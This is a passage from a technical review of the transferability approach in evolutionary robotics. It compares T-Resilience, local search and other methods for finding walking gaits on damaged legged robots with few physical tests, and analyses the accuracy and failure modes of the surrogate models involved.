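| Behavior features | distance, height, heading | which feet touch the ground at each time step |
| Surrogate | inverse distance weighting | support vector regression |
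| Robot tests per run | about 10 | 25 |

A robot that has to recover alone in the field can't rely on a laboratory's motion capture system, so the robot instead carried a camera that records depth as well as color. A program estimated the robot's movement from the images using simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map of the surroundings and locates the camera in it at the same time.

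Foot contacts are a standard way to describe gaits in both animals and robots. The motors receive a command every 30 milliseconds. If the program records contacts at the same rate, a three-second gait gives 100 time steps for six feet, or 600 inputs. The surrogate is a weighted sum of these inputs:

$$\hat D(x) = w_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{6} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{n,t}\, c_{n,t}(x).$$

Here $c_{n,t}(x)$ is 1 if leg $n$ touches the ground at time step $t$ in the simulation, and 0 otherwise. With 25 measurements and 600 weights, many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. Support vector regression selects one set by keeping the weights as small as possible while tolerating small errors.

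If the left middle leg has no power, gaits that rely on it in simulation perform worse on the robot, so the weights for its contacts tend to rise. A gait that keeps this foot in the air avoids those weights and gets a low predicted disparity. If the tested gaits use the unpowered leg to different degrees, a weighted sum can extrapolate to a gait that doesn't use it at all. The predicted disparity can then be lower than any measured so far, which is impossible with inverse distance weighting.

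The simpler disparity measure compares only forward distance, so it misses sideways drift unless the drift changes how far forward the robot gets. Fitness was also forward distance, and the typical gaits ended 10 to 20 cm to one side of a straight line. Koos and colleagues attribute most of this drift to the fitness function, which did not reward straightness. They also noticed that the robot often turned during its first step, because it started in the middle of its gait cycle, and then walked mostly straight.

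### Walking after damage

Koos and colleagues tested the robot intact and with five kinds of damage. They ran each method five times in each condition, using about 4,000 tests on the robot. For reference, they used a hand-designed tripod gait, in which three legs support the robot while the other three swing forward. This gait works well on an intact robot and badly on a damaged one. When one leg was unpowered or shortened, or a middle leg was missing, the robot using this gait also made about a quarter turn in three seconds.

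Koos and colleagues compared T-Resilience mainly with local search, which this time started from a random controller instead of a winner from simulation. Local search needs less computing, so it can make about 50 robot tests in the time T-Resilience takes for 25. The table gives local search's results after 25 and about 50 tests. All values except those for the tripod gait are medians, calculated from the differences that the paper reports. Distances are in centimeters, measured by motion capture over a three-second run. The p-values in parentheses compare local search with T-Resilience.

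| Condition | Tripod gait | Local search, 25 tests | Local search, 50 tests | T-Resilience, 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 78 | 17 (0.008) | 31 (0.008) | 76 |
| Left middle leg unpowered | 26 | 27 (0.008) | 28 (0.016) | 61 |
| End of front right leg cut to half length | 25 | 16 (0.016) | 27 (0.151) | 45 |
| Right hind leg missing | 0 | 21 (0.151) | 28 (0.548) | 30 |
| Right middle leg missing | 15 | 19 (0.008) | 23 (0.008) | 65 |
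| Right middle and front left legs missing | 10 | 27 (0.008) | 35 (0.063) | 45 |

On the intact robot, T-Resilience matched the hand-designed tripod gait. After damage, the robot went 1.8 to 4.5 times as far with T-Resilience as with the tripod gait, in the cases where the tripod gait still moved it forward. With a middle leg missing, it covered more than four fifths of the tripod gait's distance on six legs. The exception was the lost hind leg, where T-Resilience had little advantage over local search.

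Each method had only five runs, which limits how small the p-values can be. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value for comparing two methods is 2/252, or 0.008. A value of 0.008 therefore means that the worst run of T-Resilience beat the best run of local search. The tripod gait has one fixed distance per condition, and the smallest possible p-value for a comparison with it is 0.063. T-Resilience reached that value in all five damaged conditions, so every one of its runs beat the tripod gait, but with five runs this p-value can't fall below the usual 0.05 threshold.

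For the robot with two missing legs, the paper gives inconsistent p-values for the comparison between T-Resilience and 50-test local search, with 0.016 in the main text and 0.063 in the appendix that lists each comparison. The more cautious 0.063 is safer to use. With that value, T-Resilience was significantly better than local search in five of six conditions after the same number of tests, and in three of six after the same time.

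Koos and colleagues also tried two other methods on the first four conditions. One was a policy gradient method, which tests many small variations of a controller to estimate which direction of change improves it. Each update took 15 tests, so there was time for only two to four updates, and the robot went 2.1 to 4.5 times as far with T-Resilience.

The other was a version of the starfish robot's method, which corrects the self-model before evolving a gait in it. After damage, its best median was 19 cm, and in some conditions the robot went backward. Koos and colleagues say this happened because the corrected model did not always match the actual body, and because gaits evolved in the model had an ordinary reality gap even on the intact robot. Their version measured the robot's tilt with an onboard accelerometer instead of the external camera used in 2006, so it had a harder task than the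 original.

None of these methods is a strong baseline with only 25 or 50 trials. That is very few for a search that starts at random and has to learn 24 parameters, and published policy gradient studies on walking robots typically used more than 1,000. The results show that even a simulation of the wrong body helps a great deal when robot tests are scarce.

It is less clear how much the disparity predictions contributed, because the comparison again left out blind retesting. If 10% of the gaits evolved in the intact self-model worked on the damaged robot, testing 25 of them at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one that worked. If only 2% did, the chance would be 40%.

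Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe a later experiment by the group in which an algorithm first collected thousands of different gaits in a simulation of the intact six-legged robot. A second algorithm then chose which gaits to try on the damaged robot, basing each choice on the results of earlier tries. It found fast gaits for every kind of damage tested, with about a dozen robot tests. Unlike T-Resilience, this method looks directly for gaits that perform well on the robot and doesn't predict disparity.

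### When the robot's own measurements are wrong

The onboard camera introduced a new source of error. With the tripod gait on the intact robot, the camera program estimated 75 cm when motion capture measured 78 cm. With the right middle leg missing, it estimated 4 cm instead of 15 cm, and with two legs missing, 16 cm instead of 10 cm. The largest of these errors, 11 cm, exceeds the 10 cm disparity that Koos and colleagues set as the limit for the final controller.

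In several runs, local search found gaits that made the camera program greatly overestimate how far the robot had gone. This is the same problem as a simulation-only behavior, except that the search exploits a sensor and not a simulator. The score that local search maximizes is

$$F_{\text{camera}}(x) = F_{\text{real}}(x) + s(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the camera's error for controller $x$.

Koos and colleagues observed that T-Resilience was less sensitive to these errors, because it uses the camera differently. During the search, it only compares the camera's distance with the self-model's prediction. That prediction is the real distance plus the simulator's error $e(x)$, so the real distance cancels out of the difference:

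$$D(x) = \lvert F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{camera}}(x) \rvert = \lvert e(x) - s(x) \rvert.$$

If a gait covers 30 cm both in the self-model and in reality but the camera program reports 90 cm, local search would treat it as excellent and keep it. T-Resilience would record a disparity of 60 cm and steer away from similar gaits. Koos and colleagues call this a "credibility check" on the measurements.

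A bad gait can pass the check only if the self-model and the camera are wrong by about the same amount in the same direction. This should be rare, because their errors have different causes. The self-model's errors come from damage and contact with the ground, while the camera program's errors come from estimating movement between images. A camera error alone can also make the check reject a good gait.

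Even with this check, T-Resilience could still choose a gait whose distance the camera greatly overestimated, because it picks whichever of the 25 tested controllers went farthest according to the camera. The motion capture results suggest that this did little harm here.

Koos and colleagues describe their analysis of the sensor errors as preliminary and don't report how many runs were affected. The explanation is still convincing because it follows from what each method maximizes. Some of the gap between the two methods probably comes from local search optimizing a faulty measurement, and a better sensor would narrow it.

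### Hundreds of gaits from one search

A robot needs more than a forward gait to be useful, so Cully and Mouret evolved a repertoire of simple controllers for the same six-legged robot, undamaged. Each controller takes the robot to a different place, and a planner could steer it by running one after another. Evolving every controller separately would take far too long, so their algorithm, TBR-Evolution, collects them all in a single search. It keeps the turning gaits that a search for a forward gait would usually discard.

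The search has three objectives. A controller scores higher on novelty when its three-second run ends far from the 15 nearest endpoints of other controllers. It scores higher on quality when the robot's body finishes pointing along the curve it has walked, so that the next controller can take over smoothly. Support vector regression again predicts transferability from foot contacts, but disparity is now the distance between the simulated and real endpoints.

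The search ranks each controller's quality and transferability only against its neighbors. A controller's transferability rank is the number of its 15 neighbors with a lower predicted disparity, so lower is better. Suppose one controller moves the robot 50 cm with a predicted disparity of 12 cm, while all its neighbors are above 15 cm. Its rank is 0, the best possible. Another controller moves the robot only 10 cm and has a predicted disparity of 4 cm, but five of its neighbors are below that, so its rank is 5. If the search compared raw disparities across all controllers, the second would score better. Long walks usually have more time to go wrong, so such a comparison would tend to fill the repertoire with controllers that barely move.

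The algorithm applies the same priorities when deciding which controllers to keep in the repertoire. If a new controller takes the robot close to where a stored one does, the algorithm first compares their predicted disparities. It compares how well the robot is pointing only if the disparity is acceptable. This keeps it from storing a turn that looks good in simulation but that the real robot can't make.

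Cully and Mouret made five runs of 3,000 generations each, with one test on the robot every 50 generations, or 60 tests per run. The resulting repertoires contained 352 to 394 controllers (median 375). They covered the areas in front of and behind the robot, but not those directly to its sides.

To check the repertoires, Cully and Mouret divided the reachable area into 30 zones and tested one controller from each zone on the robot. The median distance between the predicted and actual endpoints was 13.5 cm. About three quarters of the controllers ended within 20 cm of the predicted point, though each run also had a few that ended much farther away.

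These walks were about 20 to 60 cm long, so an error of 13.5 cm is roughly a quarter to two thirds of the distance walked. Cully and Mouret consider it acceptable given the robot's size, its loose joints and the precision of the camera program. The error is still much larger than the spacing of the controllers' endpoints. In a simulation-only version of the experiment, an average point in the main area was only about 2 cm from the nearest endpoint. A real robot could not use such small differences, so it would have to check its position after each short walk and plan again, as Cully and Mouret suggest.

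They estimate that 100 to 150 controllers in a typical repertoire are usable, or about two for every robot test. This may be optimistic, because they applied the success rate of the tested controllers to every controller with a predicted disparity below 15 cm, and the tested ones had the best predicted transferability in their zones.

Cully and Mouret also used the transferability approach to evolve a controller for a single target, 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. With 20 tests on the robot, the median error was 4.5 cm, a third of the repertoire's (p = 0.06). With 8 to 14 tests, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. So a repertoire makes sense for a robot that has to go anywhere, while a separate search for each movement makes sense if the robot needs only a few precise ones.

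The experiment didn't include a search on the physical robot without the transferability objective, so it can't show how much that objective improved the endpoints. The simulation-only version gives some reason to think the objective was needed, because many of its controllers for hard-to-reach places exploited inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements that would be impossible in reality.

### A humanoid robot

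A humanoid is a harder test of the method's basic hypothesis. The quadruped's simulator was most accurate for slow, stable gaits, and a six-legged robot can always keep at least three feet on the ground. A two-legged robot has far fewer stable gaits, and a small irregularity can make it fall. Most of its useful gaits may be the kind that simulators predict least reliably.

*Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, 2013) applied the approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. Its controller used central pattern generators, coupled oscillators modeled on the nerve circuits that produce rhythmic movement in animals. These need little computing power but are hard to tune. The search optimized predicted transferability alongside several measures of walking in simulation, and used a few tests on the robot to train the predictor.

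Cully and Mouret count this study among the method's successes and report that it took no more than 25 tests on the robot. That is few for a walking humanoid, but it doesn't show how far or how reliably the robot walked. The study is therefore evidence that the approach can be used on a biped, but it supports the claim that the approach beats the alternatives much less strongly than the six-legged experiments do.

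### Many environments in place of reality

The method needs a fast evaluation that is sometimes wrong and a slow one that is right, but the slow one doesn't have to involve a robot. Pinville and colleagues used a test in many simulated environments instead. Besides the two-letter maze, they tried a task in which a robot must find four balls and carry them to a basket. In 600 arrangements that the search had never used, their controllers collected a median of 2.23 balls, compared with 0.74 for the method modeled on Jakobi's. Their surrogate predicts a score directly rather than the mismatch between two scores. It also had far more data, from 5,500 slow evaluations in the ball task and 10,000 in the maze, so these results don't show that a surrogate can learn enough from 10 or 25 measurements.

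## When did the predictor mislead the search?

The surrogate model could roughly rank controllers by how much their behavior differed between simulation and reality, but it was least reliable for behaviors unlike any already tested. It did worst on a six-legged robot missing a hind leg, where about half of the robot tests produced no usable data. Even with perfect predictions, the search could not have found some good controllers.

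### How accurate were the predictions?

Measuring a surrogate's accuracy requires knowing the true disparity of many controllers outside its data. On a robot, this would take far more tests than the method is supposed to need, so in their 2013 journal paper, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used a simple simulator as the simulation and a better one in place of reality.

| Tests in the better simulator | Correlation of predicted with true disparity | Prediction error |
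|---|---|---|
| about 25 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| about 45 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions rise exactly in line with the true values, and 0 would mean no such relation. For normally distributed values, a correlation $\rho$ of 0.75 gives the probability that the surrogate puts two random controllers in the right order:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 0.77.$$

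Guessing would give 0.5, so the surrogate was useful but made many mistakes.

The 20 extra tests reduced the error and left the correlation almost unchanged. This is possible because predictions that are all too low by the same amount still correlate perfectly with the true values. Dominance depends only on the order of the candidates, so the extra tests would hardly have improved selection. They would have helped more with the final choice, which compares each predicted disparity with a fixed threshold.

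These figures probably overstate how well the surrogate worked on real robots. Simulated feet don't catch on loose floor tiles, and two simulators may share simplifications, such as perfectly rigid legs, that are false for any real robot. The quadruped search also had only about 10 tests, not 25. A more realistic check would be to fit the surrogate to ten of the controllers that Mouret and colleagues mapped with 5,500 robot runs, then compare its predictions with the results for the rest.

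### How can a very bad behavior look acceptable?

Inverse distance weighting averages the measured disparities, so its predictions can't be lower than the smallest or higher than the largest. The lower limit only makes the search too cautious, but the upper limit is more dangerous because the predictor underestimates the disparity of any untested gait that transfers worse than all the tested ones.

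Suppose the surrogate uses only one behavior feature, speed, scaled from 0 to 1. Gaits at speeds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have run on the robot, with disparities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. In this invented example, the true disparity triples with each further step:

| Speed | Tested? | True disparity | Predicted disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | yes | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.9 | 0.90 |
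| 0.8 | no | 2.7 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | no | 8.1 | 0.62 |

The formula predicts a lower disparity for the fastest gait than for the gait at 0.6, and only a thirteenth of the true value, although a person looking at the first three rows would expect the fastest gait to transfer very badly. As a gait gets farther from all the tested gaits, their weights even out and the slow, accurate ones count for more, so the predicted disparity falls while the true disparity rises.

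The fastest gait would pass a disparity threshold of 1. If simulated fitness rises with speed, this gait also dominates the gaits at 0.6 and 0.8, because it has higher fitness, lower predicted disparity and greater diversity.

A single robot test would correct most of this. Once the surrogate's data include the measured 8.1, its prediction for the gait at 0.8 rises from 0.72 to 3.85, which is now too high. But the fastest gait is only 0.4 away from the nearest tested one, so with a diversity threshold of 0.5 it would never be tested, and the search could return it as the final result.

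Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis argue that unrealistic jumps are easy to rule out, but this is true only if the predictor can learn a cutoff or follow a trend. Inverse distance weighting can rule out a jump only after a similar behavior has performed badly on the robot. Support vector regression can follow a trend, but with few tests the trend may be wrong.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would like future simulators to report how much confidence to place in each result. One way is to run the same behavior many times under different conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and see how much the fitness varies. A fast gait that depends on one exact friction value would give scattered results, and the search could lower its score before any robot test. As with training on noise, this can expose only errors in quantities that the program varies.

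### Does selection favor the surrogate's errors?

The reality gap comes partly from selection for the simulator's errors, and a surrogate has errors too. Its prediction is

$$\hat D(x) = D(x) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the prediction error. A search that prefers low $\hat D$ favors controllers with low true disparity, but also those whose disparity the surrogate underestimates.

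Suppose 100 gaits all have a true disparity of 1.0, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. On average, the lowest of the 100 predictions would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value, or almost exactly 0. The gait with that prediction would appear to transfer perfectly, though it would actually transfer no better than the others.

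Inverse distance weighting limits this effect, because no prediction can be lower than the best measurement. But gaits with similar features get similar predictions, so their errors are correlated. The surrogate can therefore overestimate how well a whole region of gaits transfers, and the population can settle there.

Selection for fitness adds to the problem if fast gaits transfer less often. Suppose the surrogate classifies 80% of gaits correctly, whether or not they transfer, and that 60% of moderately fast gaits transfer but only 10% of the fastest do. Out of 100 moderately fast gaits, the surrogate approves 48 that transfer and 8 that don't, so 86% of the approved gaits transfer. Out of 100 of the fastest gaits, it approves 8 that transfer and 18 that don't, so only 31% of the approved gaits transfer. Although the surrogate is equally accurate in both groups, a search that pushes toward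 the fastest approved gaits will mostly find gaits that don't transfer.

In surrogate-based optimization, a version of this is known as the "false optima" problem. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main weakness of searches that work from a fixed set of measurements. The population converges on a region that looks good only because the surrogate has no data like it, and no new measurements are made that could correct the error. If the search can make a few true evaluations during the run, the results can remove the false optimum.

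The transferability approach makes such evaluations, but it doesn't aim them at false optima. Han and colleagues describe choosing what to evaluate as balancing candidates that look best against candidates in unexplored regions. The diversity threshold depends only on how different a candidate is from those already tested. A promising gait that closely resembles a tested one therefore never qualifies, even if the small difference between them makes it fail. On the six-legged robot, Koos and colleagues did test the most promising controller at the end of each run, which could catch a false optimum, but too late for the search to use the result.

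In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) studied how much accuracy a search needs from its surrogate. They used an artificial surrogate that computed which of two candidates was truly better, then reversed the answer with a chosen probability. This let them vary its accuracy from 50% to 100% on standard mathematical test problems, with a population of 40 and up to 2,000 true evaluations.

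A more accurate surrogate improved the results, but how much depended on how the algorithm used it. The strategy most like the transferability approach ran for 30 generations on predictions alone, then evaluated the candidate predicted to be best. It did better than the other strategies over a broad range of accuracies, and its results were robust above a certain accuracy.

The transferability approach is probably less tolerant of errors than these experiments suggest, because Hanawa and colleagues used random errors. Their surrogate made each comparison afresh, so a bad candidate that won one comparison by luck would probably lose the next. At 77% accuracy, the chance of it winning five in a row by mistake is $0.23^5$, or less than one in a thousand. An interpolated disparity stays the same until the next robot test, so if it is wrong about a gait, the search can favor that gait for 20 generations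 in a row.

A more modern predictor might not help much with so few tests. Han and colleagues compared a Gaussian process and a radial basis function network with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial data sets. Given 20 measurements, all three accurately predicted a smooth function with two inputs and a single valley, but they did poorly on a function with many small valleys. With 300 measurements, TabPFN was clearly the best on the function with many valleys. It also had the lowest error on 22 of 30 benchmark functions with ten inputs and 100 measurements, but Han and colleagues concluded that it can't replace conventional predictors in every problem.

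With 10 or 25 robot tests, the shape of the disparity function probably matters more than the choice of model. The quadruped was a favorable case because its regions of good and bad transfer were large and connected.

The gait repertoires of the six-legged robot offer some evidence from a real machine. The researchers checked the controllers with the best predicted transferability in each zone, which could easily favor controllers whose transferability was overestimated. In every run, a few controllers ended far from the predicted point. Selecting for overestimates would produce this pattern, but we can't tell how much it contributed without a random sample of controllers for comparison.

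*Online adaptation*, a set of slides presenting the approach, defends it partly by saying that it learns a constraint and so makes "no crazy predictions". This is partly right, because a surrogate for fitness can predict a walking distance that no robot could reach, while a surrogate for disparity can only make the search more or less likely to accept a simulated result. But the simulator can also produce crazy results, and the search may accept them if the predicted disparity is too low.

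### What happened when the researchers changed the method?

The journal paper also reports several variants that did worse. They help show which parts of the method matter, although the explanations below are inferences from how each variant works.

In one variant, the surrogate measured the similarity of two controllers by comparing their whole simulated paths instead of a few behavior features. The prediction error rose from 0.72 to 1.13 as the number of tests increased, although more data should normally improve predictions.

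Paths probably misled the predictor because they record where a robot went more than how it walked. For example, a fast gait that covers 900 mm straight ahead ends 466 mm from an otherwise identical gait that heads 30° to the left, but 450 mm from a slow shuffle that goes 450 mm straight ahead. By path distance, the shuffle is therefore slightly more similar to the first gait than the other fast gait is. With the behavior features and ranges from the earlier example, the two fast gaits are about 0.17 apart because their headings differ, and the shuffle is at least 0.30 away. The simulator's errors depend on things like speed and foot contact, so the two fast gaits are likely to have similar disparities.

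When similarity is this misleading, the predictor gives heavy weight to tests of the wrong controllers, so each additional test can introduce more errors. A high disparity measured on a fast gait raises the predicted disparity of a shuffle that transfers well, and a low disparity measured on the shuffle makes a near-copy of the fast gait look transferable.

Another variant, which also performed badly, kept the features as inputs but also measured disparity by comparing the simulated run's features with the real run's. If the simulated robot walks 900 mm forward while the real one slides 900 mm sideways without turning, their distance, average height and final heading all match. The measured disparity is therefore zero, although the robots end 1,273 mm apart. This false zero enters the surrogate's data and lowers the disparity it predicts for all similar gaits. Better interpolation can't correct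 the error because the measurement itself is wrong.

So a few features are enough to group gaits that are likely to share the simulator's errors, but measuring an error requires a much more complete record.

The journal paper also found that when several candidates passed the diversity threshold, testing one at random worked better than always testing the most different one. The most different candidates tend to be extreme, such as a robot that spins in place or falls at once. If three features form a cube and the first test is at its center, the farthest points are the eight corners. With a population that covered the whole cube, the search would test all eight corners before anything in between. A budget of ten tests would then leave only one for the rest of the space, including any ordinary walking gaits. The extreme tests would probably also have high disparities, which would raise the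 average and make moderate gaits harder to distinguish from one another.

This result is hard to reconcile with the short introduction by Mouret and colleagues, which says the quadruped search tests the individual most different from the rest of the population. The two rules aren't identical, because a population that has already moved toward good gaits contains fewer extremes. Still, Mouret and colleagues list how to update the surrogate among the choices that need more investigation.

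Removing the diversity objective also gave poor results. Without it, the search optimizes only simulated fitness until the second robot test, and the population soon converges on one simulated peak. If that peak doesn't exist in reality, a robot test there will reveal a high disparity, but by then the population may contain only near-copies of the tested gait. In that case, the surrogate correctly predicts a high disparity for all of them, but the search has no candidates elsewhere and none different enough to qualify for another robot test.

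### The missing hind leg

The lost hind leg was the only damage for which T-Resilience had no significant advantage over local search after the same number of robot tests. Five runs per method may have been too few to show an advantage, but Koos and colleagues also found that the result was weak because the robot tipped over in about half of the 25 tests and their program ignored those tests.

When the robot is missing a hind leg, many fast gaits from the self-model of the intact robot are unstable, and the tripod gait also made it fall. Since the search chose its tests at random from a population with a wide range of trade-offs, it often picked gaits that had high simulated fitness but transferred very poorly. Many of these tests were uninformative even when the robot stayed upright.

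That left only 12 or 13 measurements for a surrogate with hundreds of foot contacts as inputs. The missing half of the tests was also biased toward gaits that lean heavily on the lost leg, because those are the most likely to tip the robot. The surrogate therefore had little or no data on the behaviors that were most important to rule out, and the gaits that stayed upright would make the self-model look more accurate than it was.

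A simple remedy would be to record each fall as a large fixed disparity. This wouldn't require measuring how far the robot got, and it would raise the predicted disparity for gaits that rely on the hind leg. The value would have to be chosen carefully, since a very large one could obscure the differences between the gaits that stayed upright. Falls are less of a problem for local search, because it only has to reject a controller that gets no farther than the current best.

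Whether the predictor misled the search depended heavily on the robot's balance. When the robot lost a middle leg, it stayed stable enough for the tests to be informative, and T-Resilience clearly beat local search.

Koos and colleagues conclude that a better self-model makes the method more efficient, and that in extreme cases the method might find no satisfactory controller. For severe damage that nobody can repair, they suggest updating the self-model and then running T-Resilience on the new one. The update could use data from tests the robot has already run, which would be another reason to keep the data from tests in which it fell.

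### What would a perfect predictor miss?

Even if the surrogate predicted every controller's disparity exactly, the search would still pass over some good controllers, because it selects for agreement between simulation and reality and only indirectly for success on the robot.

Some controllers perform very well both in simulation and in reality, but behave differently in each. Suppose a simulated gait covers 1,200 mm straight ahead, and the real robot covers 1,200 mm in a direction 30° to the left. If fitness is the distance covered, the gait is equally good in both, but the two robots end 621 mm apart. A perfect predictor would predict a high disparity, and the search would select against the gait.

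Giving a controller a poor transfer score when the robot succeeds by a different route from the simulated one is defensible, because the success may be a coincidence and the simulation is then a poor guide to what similar controllers will do. Mouret and colleagues also let the experimenter choose the measure, so someone who cares only about distance can compare distances, as Koos and colleagues did on the six-legged robot. But with a cruder measure, more coincidences count as good transfer, which is how the feature-based variant went wrong.

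In the published experiments, this blind spot probably did little harm. The quadruped's two disparity maps, one based on distance and the other on paths, showed the same broad regions. In the maze, a run ended as soon as a controller succeeded on the robot, even if the robot took a different path than in simulation.

The other blind spot is more serious. As on the quadruped, the search rejects gaits that work on the robot but not in the simulator, even if they are the best in reality. Mouret and colleagues accept this loss. They expect the best real controllers to be "highly tuned behaviors instead of simpler, more robust behaviors", so a search that misses them may at least return a more dependable controller.

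The quadruped only partly supports this reply. Its controllers did behave consistently between simulation and reality, but the faster gaits that the search missed don't look especially fragile. Many of them lie on the one important peak of the real map, which is broad enough that small changes to the parameters do little harm. Gaits that worked only at exact parameter values would appear as isolated points. The map can't show whether the same gaits would still work on a different floor or with a worn motor, so the claim about robustness would need to be tested under changes like these.

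Nobody can calculate the loss for the six-legged robot, because its fastest possible gaits are unknown. T-Resilience matched the hand-designed gait on the intact robot, but that gait may be far from the fastest possible.

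## How many robot tests did it need, and what do the alternatives cost?

A run of the transferability approach used 6 to 60 robot tests, while learning to walk directly on a robot usually takes hundreds. These counts leave out the work of building a simulator and the many choices the experimenter makes by hand. Some newer methods use their robot data to correct the simulator instead, and others train controllers to tolerate its errors.

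### Tests and running times

The table gives the cost of a single run, meaning one search for a controller or for a whole repertoire.

| Experiment | Controller | Robot tests | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in the T-maze | 140-bit neural network | 6 on average | about 45 minutes |
| Four-legged robot | 2 numbers | 11 | – |
| Damaged six-legged robot | 24 numbers | 25 | 19 minutes |
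| Humanoid robot | coupled oscillators | up to 25 | – |
| Repertoire for the six-legged robot | 24 numbers per gait | 60 | 2.5 hours |

The maze figures come from the 2013 journal paper. The 2018 survey of policy search gives 15 tests for the same experiment. Fifteen was probably the limit per run, since each run stopped at its first success.

The number of tests in the maze doesn't show that predicting disparity saved any. The transferability approach took 6 tests, while blind retesting would take 3.3 on average by the earlier estimate. That estimate assumes that 30% of the candidates work on the robot. If the true rate were 17%, the two methods would need about the same number of tests.

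Koos and colleagues timed T-Resilience, the version for damaged robots, against three alternatives on the same six-legged robot. These are medians:

| Method | Robot tests | Minutes on the robot | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Resilience | 25 | 6.3 | 19 |
| Local search | 50 | 8.5 | 20 |
| Policy gradient | 60 | 10.8 | 25 |
| Correcting the self-model, then evolving a gait | 25 | 3.6 | 250 |

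T-Resilience used the robot for 6.3 minutes, but the robot walked for only 75 seconds of that, in 25 tests of three seconds each. Each test took about 15 seconds of robot time, most of it presumably spent preparing for the next test.

Correcting the self-model took the least robot time, because each test moved one leg instead of making the robot walk. Computing took up nearly all of the method's 250 minutes. After each new test, the program had to check every candidate model against all the tests so far, so a run needed about 970,000 simulations just to find the model, compared with about 100,000 for T-Resilience's entire search.

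These times date from 2013 and a setup with 16 processor cores. Koos and colleagues expected faster computers to widen T-Resilience's lead over methods that learn on the robot, because only computing time would shrink. By the same reasoning, the method that corrects a self-model would benefit even more. If everything except the robot's own time ran a hundred times faster, T-Resilience would take 6.4 minutes and the self-model method 6.1. But a faster computer alone would not have made the self-model method's gaits work on the robot.

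All four budgets are small compared with those in earlier work on learning directly on a robot. Koos and colleagues cite two evolutionary experiments with damaged robots. One, with a four-legged robot that broke a leg, took about 670 trials and two hours. The other, with a snake-like robot, took about 600 trials and ten hours.

The alternative closest to T-Resilience in number of robot tests is the group's later method, described by Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, which chooses among thousands of simulated gaits. It needs about a dozen tests, half as many as T-Resilience, but the simulations have to be run before the robot is damaged.

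For repertoires, the number of robot tests per gait matters more than the total. Cully and Mouret calculate that their method is about 25 times faster than evolving each controller separately to a similar accuracy. They divide 60 tests by an estimated 100 to 150 usable controllers, which gives 0.4 to 0.6 tests per controller, and compare this with 8 to 14 tests for a separate search. Those ranges give a factor between 13 and 35. If we count only the 30 controllers per repertoire that they tested on the robot, each controller took two tests, and the factor falls to between 4 and 7.

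### What the counts leave out

Local search doesn't need a simulator, so a full comparison would include the time spent building one for T-Resilience. For the six-legged robot, this meant giving each simulated body part the mass of the real one and reproducing how the motors respond to commands. A laboratory that already simulates its robot has done this work, but for a new robot it could easily take longer than a 19-minute run.

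The experimenter also has to choose how to measure disparity, which behavior features to use, how often to test, and how much disparity to accept in the final controller. Mouret and colleagues call several of their implementation choices arbitrary, but some matter a great deal, since the journal paper's variants with other features or another disparity measure did clearly worse. Someone with a new robot may need extra tests to find choices that work. The 25 tests don't include the preliminary experiments in which Koos and colleagues tried other rules for selecting tests and other measures of diversity.

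Robot tests also need measuring equipment. The quadruped experiment used a motion capture system to measure disparity, which few robots have outside a laboratory. The six-legged robot carried a camera instead, but the program that turned the images into distances needed computing time and made errors. In the repertoire experiment, someone also had to carry the robot back to its starting point.

Some of the testing in these studies served to evaluate the method, and someone who only wants a working gait doesn't have to repeat it. This includes the 5,500 robot runs that mapped the quadruped's search space, the roughly 4,000 controllers tested in the damage study, and the more than 30 hours of robot time for the repertoire study.

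Counting tests also ignores that some cost more than others. The search has to try unfamiliar behaviors to find where the simulator is wrong, and some of them will make the robot fall. A small six-legged robot can tip over a dozen times in a run, as it did without its hind leg, and keep working, but a single fall by a tall humanoid may cost more than all the other tests together.

### Would a larger controller need more tests?

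Mouret and colleagues considered about ten tests realistic for the quadruped partly because the problem was simple, with two parameters to optimize and many good solutions. That number therefore doesn't reliably predict how many tests a large neural network would need.

A controller with more parameters doesn't necessarily need more robot tests. The surrogate predicts disparity from what the simulated robot does, so its inputs can stay the same when parameters are added. The six-legged robot's controller had twelve times as many parameters as the quadruped's, but its search used only a little more than twice as many tests.

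A more flexible controller, however, can find more ways to exploit the simulator, and an interpolating surrogate can account for each one only after the robot has tested that behavior or a similar one. Suppose all exploits are equally common and each robot test reveals one at random. If there are three exploits, ten tests will reveal all of them about 95% of the time. With 20 exploits, 25 tests will reveal only 14 or 15 on average, and with 100 exploits, the same number of tests will reveal about 22. The search can still use the exploits that the tests missed, and it will tend to favor them because the surrogate has no data showing that they transfer badly.

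Sensors make the disparity harder to predict. The quadruped's gait is the same in every test, but a network that reacts to its surroundings may behave well on a flat floor and badly on a slope. One test then measures the disparity in only one situation, and the surrogate would need data from others. Cully and Mouret leave open how to combine feedback controllers with a repertoire.

The maze controller, a neural network that used sensors, needed only six robot tests. But Jakobi's version of that network had just ten neurons, and the task had a clear point of success where the search could stop. Neither is true of, say, a large network that has to keep a humanoid walking over rough ground.

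### Avoiding errors or correcting them

The approach can work with so few tests only if learning where the simulator fails takes less data than the alternatives. Mouret and colleagues compare it with learning fitness on the real robot and with correcting the simulator.

A surrogate for real fitness, like those in the quadruped comparison, has to learn the mechanics of walking from a few trials. A repaired simulator keeps its existing physics but must also model the remaining details correctly, such as what a foot does when it slips. The transferability approach only has to predict that the simulator is wrong about slipping gaits for the search to avoid them.

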